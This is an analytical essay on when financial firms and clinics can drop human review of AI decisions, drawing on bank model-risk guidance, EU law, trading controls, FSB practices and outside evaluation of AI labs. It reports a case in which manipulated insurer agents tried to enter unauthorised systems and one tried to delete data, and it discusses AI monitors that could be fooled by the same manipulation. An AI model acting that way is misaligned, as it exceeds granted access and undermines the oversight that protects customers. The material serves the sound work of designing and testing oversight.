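In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued model risk guidance known as SR 11-7. It advised banks to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval, and to review each model at least once a year. Its best-known idea is "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed, objective people who can get the model changed.

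On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. If a validator writes a memo showing that a lending model refuses too many self-employed applicants, and nobody acts on it, the challenge has not been effective.

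Validation under SR 26-2 starts by checking whether the model's design makes sense, including its assumptions and choice of data. The bank then compares the model's outputs with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If a model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default and 450 defaulted instead of about 300, the model may need recalibrating, or the economy may have changed. The bank also keeps monitoring the model after the first validation, because the bank's customers and products can change.

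Outcomes analysis gives lenders an advantage over many clinics because a lender eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid. Doctronic's renewals, by contrast, were scored against physicians' opinions.

A bank that buys a model remains responsible for it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the bank, or an outside party, to validate the vendor's product even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The vendor's own test results can be part of this validation but can't replace it.

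The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) how some large international banks handle AI they buy from vendors. The banks ask vendors for standard disclosures and run their own tests when these are incomplete. They read vendors' release notes to spot AI features the bank hasn't approved, and their contracts require vendors to notify them of changes. If a bank still can't get enough assurance, it can restrict the product to low-risk uses, supervise it more closely or decide not to use it.

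### What SR 26-2 relaxed and left out

SR 26-2 sets lower expectations for banks than SR 11-7 did. It contains no general expectation of an annual review, and it gives more weight to the rigour of a validation than to where the validators sit in the organisation. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", a promise absent from SR 11-7, so an examiner can't object merely because a bank skipped a validation. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices, which could include using a bad lending model that puts the bank in danger.

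SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. Agentic AI plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score applicants and a language model to read their payslips and recommend a decision. The guidance applies only to the statistical model. The bank's own risk management practices are supposed to determine the controls for the language model.

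The exclusion is understandable, since the agencies wrote the guidance for models that turn data into numerical estimates, and a bank could follow it closely without learning much about a chatbot. But it leaves the systems that are hardest to test with the least guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, mentions a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

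Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 is an incomplete guide to cutting human review. It defines model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences", and its examples are mostly harms to the bank, such as losses and errors in financial statements. A model can be a small risk to the bank but a large one to its customers. If it wrongly refuses a loan, for example, the bank loses a little profit, but the applicant may be unable to buy a car they need for work.

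The guidance is more helpful about changes in how a bank uses a model. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the agencies recommend considering further analysis of the new use and reviewing the existing controls. They don't mention removing a human reviewer, but that seems to be this kind of change. Validating a score as advice to a loan officer doesn't validate it as the final decision, even if the model is unchanged.

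### The SCHUFA judgment and reliance on a score

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Data protection law already limits lenders in the EU, and the Court of Justice widened that law's reach in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the application. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information, arguing that it merely produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise,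 it reasoned, applicants would have a gap in their protection, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the agency wouldn't be responsible for the decision.

Having a loan officer make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. If officers confirm nearly every refusal the score suggests, their records may be evidence that they rely strongly on it. The court set no percentage, and a low override rate can also mean the score is usually right. A lender that wants to rely on its officers' involvement should be able to show that they consider other information and sometimes change the result because of it.

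A lender that ends routine review will still need some reviewers. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. They can obtain an explanation, put their own case and request a review of the decision.

### What a lender would have to show

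None of these rules states how much evidence a lender needs before it stops checking refusals. The lender can work out much of the answer from data it already has.

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year and its system refuses 20,000 of them. Loan officers check every refusal and overturn 6%, or 1,200. These 1,200 cases are informative because the bank makes the loans and finds out whether the borrowers repay. It never finds out whether the other 18,800 applicants would have repaid, but they would be refused with or without review, so they don't affect the comparison between the two.

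If a repaid loan earns the bank €400, a default costs it €4,000, and an officer who costs €40 an hour spends ten minutes on each refusal, the value of review depends on how many of the 1,200 borrowers default.

| | 5% default | 8% default |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 1,140 | 1,104 |
| Loans in default | 60 | 96 |
| Bank's profit on these loans | €216,000 | €57,600 |
| Cost of checking 20,000 refusals | €133,000 | €133,000 |
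| Net effect of review on the bank | +€83,000 | −€76,000 |

At a default rate of 8%, the bank would save money by ending review, but 1,104 people a year would lose loans that they would have repaid. Another 96 would avoid a debt they couldn't pay, which may be better for them. A validator who looked only at the bank's finances would approve the change. The evidence should therefore include the number of creditworthy people the bank would newly refuse. The bank should decide the maximum acceptable number before it sees the results, much as the FSB prefers performance thresholds that firms set before a system produces its outputs.

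The bank also needs to know who the 1,200 people are. If recent immigrants with short credit histories are 5% of applicants but 25% of those whom officers rescue, ending review would harm them disproportionately, and the average would not show this. Checking files one at a time may not be the best protection, though, because an officer who sees only individual files may never notice that the system treats a group unfairly.

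The FSB gives an example of a retail lender with a machine-learning model too complex to explain fully. Before deployment, the lender's consumer compliance experts examined the model's inputs and outputs for discrimination. They found features that looked harmless but correlated with characteristics that lenders may not use, and the lender dropped these features. Because it couldn't fully assess the model's design, the lender also set higher performance standards and planned to monitor the model frequently and run its older non-AI model alongside for comparison. These controls could find a pattern that a loan officer would miss, but they wouldn't help an applicant whose file contains an unusual mistake.

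Appeals might help that applicant, but the bank should measure how well they work before relying on them. It could send out a random 2,000 refusals without review, of which officers would have overturned about 120. If appeals lead to only 30 similar loans, they achieve about a quarter of what review would have. An officer should then check the remaining files, and the bank should invite the other 90 or so applicants to reapply so that the experiment doesn't leave them worse off.

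All this measures what review currently adds. To find out how many good applicants both the system and the officers refuse, the bank would have to lend to some of the people both refused. If it lent to 500 of them, chosen at random, and 20% defaulted, it would lose €400,000 on the 100 defaults and earn €160,000 on the rest, so the test would cost €240,000. It would also leave 100 people with debts they couldn't repay. Smaller loans would reduce both the bank's loss and these debts. The bank could instead check credit records to see whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This would be cheaper, but the evidence would be weaker because those lenders may have charged more or known more about the applicants.

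Both methods are slow because borrowers take months or years to default. A bank that changes its model every few months may be judging the new model by loans that an older one refused. If the bank collected its data in good economic times, the default rate among refusals that officers overturned could be much higher in a recession than in its data. That would make review less valuable to the bank, though a model trained in good times may also make more mistakes for officers to find.

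### Algorithmic trading without approval of each order

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in a second, so in markets too fast for people to keep up, financial firms no longer approve each decision. Since January 2018, the EU's MiFID II directive and the detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 2017/589 have required firms to control the algorithm instead.

| Point in the process | What the trading firm must do |
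|---|---|
| Before use | Test the algorithm away from live trading, and have a person designated by senior management authorise its deployment |
| At deployment | Set limits on the number of instruments and venues, the size and number of orders, and the positions the strategy can build up |
| For each order | Run automatic checks that block orders outside limits on price, value or volume |
| During trading | Have the responsible trader and a separate risk control function monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event |
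| In an emergency | Use a "kill functionality" to cancel any or all orders that have not yet been executed |
| Every year | Assess and validate the systems and controls, with senior management approving the validation report |

People still oversee the trading by setting limits and watching for trouble instead of approving orders. The precedent shows that a regulator can let a firm drop pre-decision review if the firm replaces it with specific controls.

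All the controls have to work together, because a stop function is of little use if nobody recognises when to use it. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't act on them.

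Some of this also applies to lending. A bank can cap the size of loan that the system decides, test each update before release, and switch applications back to officers if the refusal rate jumps. But a trading firm soon sees a bad trade in its accounts, whereas a wrong refusal looks the same to a bank as a right one. A bank that refuses 20,000 applications a year averages about 55 refusals a day, and chance alone will usually put the daily count anywhere from 42 to 68. If a fault wrongly refused five more people every day, no single day would look unusual. The excess would be clear in a monthly total, provided the mix of applicants stayed the same, but by then the bank would have wrongly turned away about 150 more people. If the system had refused too many good applicants from the beginning, the refusal rate would never change and the bank would get no warning.

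Trading firms and lenders also have different incentives. A trading firm pays for most of its algorithm's mistakes, so it has good reason to set tight limits. A lender loses money on bad loans but little on wrong refusals, so it will tend to watch defaults more closely than refusals. Supervisors who accept the trading model for credit decisions should therefore ask for regular checks on a random sample of refusals, a requirement with no equivalent in the trading rules.

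### The FSB's draft and final guidance

The FSB published its draft practices for consultation on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The 12 practices cover all types of financial institution and AI, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. They are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden's guide to the draft, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expects them to influence supervisors because they bring together what major regulators already ask for.

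In the draft, the FSB considers oversight effective only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Incentive matters because a loan officer with a throughput target may have the ability and authority to intervene but still approve everything. The draft suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and checking whether their oversight is effective. Firms should investigate reviewers who always agree with an AI agent as well as those who constantly override it.

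The draft presents human approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight, and suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in health insurance claims. In other forms, people step in when the system has low confidence, set limits for a highly autonomous system, or hear customers' appeals against loan refusals. Firms can move between these forms when performance measures or users' requests trigger a change. This supports reducing review in stages, but the draft gives no catch rate, sample size or acceptable error rate for doing so, so a bank could follow the practice after testing either 200 cases or 20,000.

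Its case studies are more concrete. One bank postponed deploying a machine-learning model for trading after finding that it didn't consistently beat the existing model and that its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. An insurer gave only some of its claims staff a language model to help process claims, had qualified people check the output and sent none of it directly to customers. It planned to expand only after further tests. Both firms treated an unconvincing or incomplete result as a reason to wait, as one would hope when no regulator has to approve the system.

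The FSB (2026) published responses from banking and insurance associations and from groups concerned with AI standards. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the effort to develop a globally consistent approach and emphasised the benefits of newer AI. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, from an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks. It called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution", an assessment that does not cover risks across the financial system. If ten lenders rely on the same model, each can validate it on its own customers, but all ten may refuse an applicant whom the model misjudges.

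Some supervisors worry more about demanding too much evidence than too little. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in a July speech that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated less strictly, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. Her position is compatible with strict standards for lending, since few people would consider refusing someone a mortgage low-risk.

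The final text is stricter about AI agents than the draft. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, the FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. It also wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already suggested approval for high-risk actions and for payments above a certain value. The FSB attributed the changes to the feedback, firms' growing interest in agents and agents' distinct risks.

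The evidence needed for a human-review trigger depends on what sets it off. Suppose a bank lets an agent rearrange customers' loan repayments. Ordinary software can send any change worth more than €5,000 to a person, whatever the agent does. But a rule that the agent must refer customers in unusual hardship works only if the agent recognises hardship. That rule therefore needs the same kind of test as a prescription system's referrals, with many cases that look routine but aren't.

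The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune quotes the final text as warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A good record is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. A manager who has watched a new employee handle 500 cases sensibly can be fairly sure that the employee won't delete the customer files because of an instruction in an email. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A bank that reduced supervision after a successful probation, as it would for a person, could miss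 this kind of failure.

### Accountability without a person in every loop

Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). There is a good case for this, because a senior executive can change the model or give loan officers more time, while a loan officer with ninety seconds per file can do neither. British regulators already hold named senior managers responsible for their parts of a bank, so they would know whom to hold accountable.

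But accountability works only if somebody discovers the error. Executives notice trading losses, but a person wrongly refused a loan often doesn't know it and can't prove it. The executive may also get a bonus for cutting costs. Making one person accountable gives that person a reason to want evidence, but it doesn't provide the evidence. If a bank removes its loan officers on the argument that an executive is accountable, that executive should have to produce the repayment record of the loans that officers approved after the AI had refused them, and explain why the bank can do without such loans.

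Banks could also have AI monitor AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the June draft this way and links the approach to the limits of human review at scale. The FSB's draft accepts that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI, but it keeps firms and individuals ultimately accountable. In one form of oversight it describes, AI raises alerts and people respond to them.

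This arrangement can stop more errors with far less checking. Suppose an agent makes a million payments a month and 1,000 are wrong. If people checked every payment and caught 40% of the errors, they would stop 400, at enormous cost. Suppose instead that an AI monitor flags 90% of the wrong payments and 1% of the correct ones. Staff receive 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are real. If they recognise 60% of those, they stop 540 wrong payments while checking only about 1% of the total. Staff might do worse than 60%, though, because about eleven out of twelve alerts are false and people learn to dismiss them.

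The result also depends heavily on whether the monitor and the agent make different mistakes. If the monitor can't detect half of the errors because it shares the agent's weaknesses, it flags only 450 and staff stop 270, fewer than in the full human check. A message that manipulates the agent might also deceive the monitor. Before a bank counts an AI monitor as a replacement for human review, it should plant errors and attempted manipulations among the agent's payments and measure how many the monitor and staff stop together.

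## Who should produce the evidence

Most evidence about human review involves a conflict of interest, because the organisations that know most about a system tend to gain most from a good result. A bank that plants errors to test its own AI monitor, for example, knows its staff and payments better than any outsider does, but it also saves money if the test goes well.

| Possible producer | Knowledge and access | Cost and speed | Independence |
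|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the system's versions, faults and training data, but not how customers' staff review its output | Cheapest and fastest for tests of the system alone | Sells the system |
| Deployer | Has the real cases, the reviewers and often the later outcomes, but usually can't inspect the model | Holds most of the data already, but must pay experts to find the right answers | Saves money if review ends |
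| Notified body | Sees the provider's documents and can demand further tests | Charges the provider a fee and can delay a launch | Separate from the provider, which usually pays it |
| Private evaluator | Often skilled at testing AI, but sees only what the company agrees to show | Varies with the depth of the work | Depends on the contract |
| Academic group | Skilled at study design, with good access if its own hospital uses the system | Fairly cheap, but publication can take years | Usually has no stake in sales |
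| Government institute | Can employ specialists and handle secret material | Taxpayers pay, and it can cover few products | Has no stake in sales, but may follow the government's priorities |
| Regulator | Can often compel disclosure | Taxpayers pay, and few regulators have staff to run trials | Would be judging its own study |

The University of Michigan filled two of these roles in its study of Epic's sepsis model. Its own hospital ran the model, so the researchers already had the model's scores and the patients' records. But a study like this can start only after somebody has adopted the product, and this one appeared three years after Epic released the model.

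### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act gives most of the work to the provider. For every Annex III system except biometric ones, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act and then declares that the system complies.

A provider of a biometric system may also use internal control if it has fully applied the relevant European standards. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority does this instead. AI in a medical device or another regulated product goes through the assessment that the product law already requires, which often involves a notified body.

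Neither procedure is likely to produce much evidence about reviewers. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into a list of checks that an assessor could carry out, though the list has no official status. It proposes seven checks for human oversight, such as confirming that an operator can take control of the system and that its logs are tamper-evident. All seven are checks of processes or features rather than tests of performance, whereas five of the seven robustness checks are tests. A system could therefore pass all the oversight checks even if its reviewers never caught an error.

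A longer checklist wouldn't solve this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that one could add items indefinitely, such as particular skills for the overseer or a maximum shift length, and still fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. It is also unclear how often to repeat the check.

Under Annex VII of the Act, a notified body can have full access to the training and test data where relevant, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. But it does this work before the product is on the market, when there may be no customers whose reviewers it could test.

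### The draft standard on human oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations, are writing European standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act, so the standard largely settles what evidence is enough.

Human oversight used to be covered in a draft called prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) still describes it that way, based on working documents from January. The drafters have since split that draft into three parts. Part 1 now covers only logging and went out for comment in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Part 2 covers transparency. Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)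 lists Part 3 as published in August, with comments open until 7 October. Older guidance, including the interim guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), refers to the combined draft.

DIN's published table of contents for Part 3 lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for checking every output before it takes effect, and only the part on remote biometric identification has a heading about preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". This fits the reading that Article 14 contains no general duty to check each case.

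The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could lead providers to measure what reviewers do. But the clause takes up only part of a page, so it is unlikely to specify how many errors to plant or what catch rate is good enough.

In late 2026, the human oversight standard is still a draft. Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC planned to finish the standards in the last quarter of the year and to publish six of the most delayed ones directly after a favourable vote on the draft. Comments on Part 3 were still open a week into that quarter. According to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), even the quality management standard, which is further ahead, was neither published nor harmonised, although its formal vote had closed in June.

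If the duties began to apply without harmonised standards, providers of biometric systems would have to use a notified body. Once the standards are in place, providers that follow them in full can assess themselves, so finishing the standards may reduce outside scrutiny.

### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox lets the authority help design the trial before anyone collects evidence. In an EU sandbox, the provider and the authority agree on a plan, which could set the non-inferiority margin, the reference standard and the results that would stop the trial. Utah's contract with Doctronic, by contrast, listed measures but set no pass mark.

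When the trial ends, the authority writes an exit report that notified bodies and supervisory authorities must take "positively into account". A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for breaches during the trial, so it has less reason to hide failures from the authority. The public may not hear of them, because the exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree.

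Sandbox trials are also likely to be small. If a system made no dangerous errors in 500 cases, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.6%. Officials who have spent a year helping a company through a trial may also want it to succeed. Sandboxes are useful for finding out whether a protocol works and what kinds of error occur, but they are poorly suited to proving that rare errors are absent.

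### Dividing one study among several parties

None of the seven possible producers combines enough knowledge, access and independence to run a convincing study alone. But they can share one. Suppose a chain of clinics wants to stop checking an AI system's prescription renewals and plans a trial with and without review. It could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
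| Write the protocol | An outside evaluator, advised by the provider and the clinics | The provider knows the system's weak points and the clinics know the workflow, but either could design an easy test |
| Set the margin | The regulator or another public body, after hearing from patients and doctors | The margin decides how much extra harm patients may have to bear, and both companies gain from a wide one |
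| Choose the cases | The evaluator, at random from the clinics' requests, with some difficult cases added | The provider could leave out hard cases or choose ones the system has already seen |
| Run the system | The clinics, using the version on sale | Patients will get this version, without the provider's engineers standing by |
| Judge the outcomes | Experts who don't know which cases had a reviewer | Someone who wants a particular result can lean towards it in every doubtful case |
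| Analyse the data | A statistician from outside both companies, following a plan fixed in advance | With enough analyses to choose from, almost anyone can find a favourable one |
| Publish | The evaluator, after the provider has had a fixed time to point out mistakes | A provider with a veto could publish only its successes |

The provider's advice on the protocol is useful, because an evaluator who doesn't know the system's limitations could test it unfairly. But the evaluator shouldn't set the margin, because skill at testing software doesn't give anyone the authority to decide how many wrong prescriptions patients should accept.

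For a low-risk product, dividing the work among so many parties isn't worth the expense. If the clinics can afford outsiders for only part of the study, they should probably have them judge the outcomes. Another statistician can redo a bad analysis from the same data, but if a lenient judge has recorded a wrong renewal as right, no one can detect the error from the data.

The IDx-DR trial shows that such a division can work even if the company's founder leads the study, because outsiders graded the photographs.

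A provider can also pay for a whole study without controlling it. Before the first case, the provider would pay the full cost into a separate account, and the parties would publish the protocol. The contract would let the evaluator publish any result and allow only an independent safety committee to stop the trial early. The provider then couldn't cut off the money after a month of bad results. Payment would still create several conflicts of interest. For example, the provider could choose an evaluator it expected to be friendly.

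Hiring an outsider isn't enough to make a study independent. CEN's draft quality-management standard counts an audit as internal if an outside party conducts it on the organisation's behalf. By the same reasoning, a consultancy's test of a vendor's system is internal if the consultancy works for the vendor and reports only to the vendor. Buyers should ask who could have blocked the report's publication.

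### Why deployers need local evidence

Even an independent study of the provider's system can't show how good a clinic's own reviewers are. Suppose two clinics use the same system, which makes errors in 2% of renewals at both. Doctors at each clinic introduce errors into 0.3% of the correct renewals. Those at the first clinic catch 40% of the system's errors, while those at the second, who have far less time, catch 10%.

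| Errors per 10,000 renewals | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| With review | 149 | 209 |
| Without review | 200 | 200 |

Ending review would add 51 errors at the first clinic and remove nine at the second. The provider could know its own error rate perfectly and still give one of them the wrong advice. (The second clinic should also consider giving its doctors more time.)

Cases and workflow differ between clinics as well. One clinic may have many elderly patients who take ten drugs each, while another may have a pharmacist next door who phones about anything odd. The right alert threshold for Epic's second sepsis model also varied widely between health systems.

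Clinics should not each have to run a trial with 24,600 cases. A large shared trial can establish whether ending review is acceptable in clinics of a certain kind, and each clinic can then check whether it resembles them. By planting 100 errors, a clinic could estimate its reviewers' catch rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 40% from 10%. A clinic with 100 renewals a day could plant two errors a day and finish in ten weeks. The provider could supply a library of real errors from other customers, as long as the reviewers never see the library.

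The clinic also needs to audit a random sample of its own cases, because planted errors don't show how often the system makes mistakes on the clinic's patients. Part 3 of the draft standard has a section on oversight measures that deployers carry out, so a provider's instructions would be a natural place to specify both checks.

### What access an outside evaluator needs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has had different amounts of access for different reviews. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section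 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

An evaluator can find weak arguments even with limited access. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose framing and small sample made it weak evidence about risk. But documents alone won't reveal a fault that the company left out of them or never noticed.

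In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like." The update also states that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories defined beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

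EconoTimes also reports two warnings from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face. Reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. And an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The evaluator therefore has to test the whole system that a clinic buys.

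To study whether a clinic can end human review, an evaluator needs at least:

- the exact version in use, with the clinic's settings and instructions;
- the AI's drafts before doctors edited them, the edits, and the time spent on each;
- every case that the system refused or that someone excluded;
- later laboratory results, complaints and hospital admissions;
- permission to plant errors, try to manipulate the system and talk to reviewers in private.

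The model's weights aren't on this list, because an evaluator can count wrong renewals without them. The provider should instead keep the tested version available for a year or two so that others can repeat the study.

### METR's assessment and the redacted evidence

Even when outsiders have deep access to a company, the public can still be unable to check their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It is an unusually well-documented case of outsiders working inside a company, though it has little to do with prescriptions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for more than eleven weeks. The team held around 15 interviews and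 took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main calculation gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

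Readers can examine and argue about those numbers, but they can't examine a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

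Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. This is evidence of METR's independence and a reason to trust METR when readers have to take its word, but it doesn't allow them to check METR's reasoning for mistakes.

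A committee of the British House of Commons has tried to see the redacted parts of METR's report. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

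Disclosing the evidence confidentially to a second reader seems a reasonable compromise. A parliamentary committee may lack the expertise to use it, but a government institute or a rival evaluator could read it and report whether it agrees with the conclusion. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but would no longer depend on one team's judgment.

Vendors of ordinary products have a much weaker case for secrecy. The number of wrong renewals in a trial, the cases excluded and the margin would hardly help a competitor build a better system. Patients' records must stay private, but vendors can usually publish counts and anonymised descriptions of errors. A vendor that cites an outside evaluation to argue for less review should therefore publish these figures in full.

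In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the deeper worry that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, so an auditor can offer little except opaque judgment. She wants the evidence made public so that standards can develop. Her objection has less force for prescription renewals, because experts can usually agree on whether a renewal was dangerous and statisticians know how to compare two error rates. It is more serious for agents with open-ended tasks, where nobody may be able to list in advance what would count as a failure.

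### Licensed verifiers and levels of assurance

If companies can't be left to assess themselves and government regulators have too few staff, governments could license private organisations to do the assessments. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required outcome and companies must buy the services of licensed private regulators. For prescription renewals, the outcome might be a maximum rate of dangerous errors, and each private regulator would work out its own way of testing for it. Private regulators could hire specialists at market salaries and change their methods as the technology changes, both of which governments find difficult.

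In a related proposal, Miles Brundage and colleagues suggest grading how thorough an audit is, using four "AI Assurance Levels" for companies that build the most capable models. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews of Anthropic show why such labels would be useful, since "independently evaluated" could describe both a few weeks with a questionnaire and eleven weeks inside the company.

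A similar scale could apply to claims about human review. At the lowest level, an outsider would check the vendor's documents and arithmetic. At the second, experts would re-mark a random sample of outputs. At the third, the verifier would choose the cases and run the system. At the highest, the verifier would also measure reviewers' performance at several customers and keep its access after human review had ended. A low level might be enough for software that sorts letters, but a system that renews prescriptions for blood thinners should need the highest.

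The obvious objection is cost. If a full study costs €200,000, a chain that renews a million prescriptions a year would pay €0.20 per renewal in the first year, and a single practice with 25,000 renewals would pay €8. Small deployers would have to share studies, and small vendors might go out of business. That would leave the market to large companies, whose products aren't necessarily safer.

Capacity may be a harder problem, because it takes time to develop experienced evaluators, even with enough money. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work to address one question at one company. If 1,000 products a year needed the same effort, they would occupy about 600 people full-time. Most products would need less, but a licensing system that began before the verifiers existed would probably lead to long queues or superficial checks.

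Competition could also make verifiers lenient. Companies that choose their own verifier have a reason to pick one that rarely fails anybody, and a strict verifier loses business. The regulator can re-test some approved products and withdraw licences, but it would have to re-test many products to catch lenient verifiers reliably. Suppose a lenient verifier approves ten unsafe products in a year. If the regulator re-tests a random 5% of approvals, it has about a 40% chance of examining at least one of the ten. If it re-tests 20%, the chance is about 89%. The regulator therefore needs capable testers of its own, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

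It could instead assign verifiers to companies at random, at a fixed fee. Verifiers would then gain nothing by being lenient, but they would also have less reason to improve their methods, which was a main argument for using private verifiers. That trade-off seems worthwhile for decisions about whether to stop checking prescriptions, since a better test is of little use if the company can avoid it by choosing another verifier.

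## Conflicts of interest in evaluation and evaluation tools

A company that picks a lenient verifier is only one example of a conflict of interest. The table shows what people with a stake in the result could change in the trial comparing AI prescription renewals with and without a doctor's check.

| Who has the stake | What could change in the evidence |
|---|---|
| Owner of the testing tool | The standard tests leave out attacks or kinds of case that the owner's models handle badly. |
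| Whoever pays for the study | The funder picks an easy comparison, such as the AI against doctors working alone, or stops a study that is going badly. |
| Whoever grants access | The evaluator sees only the best version and the best-run clinics, and softens its criticism so that it can come back. |
| Whoever can block publication | Readers see only the studies that went well, so the average result looks too good. |
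| Supplier of the scoring model | Mistakes that the product and the scoring model share count as correct answers. |
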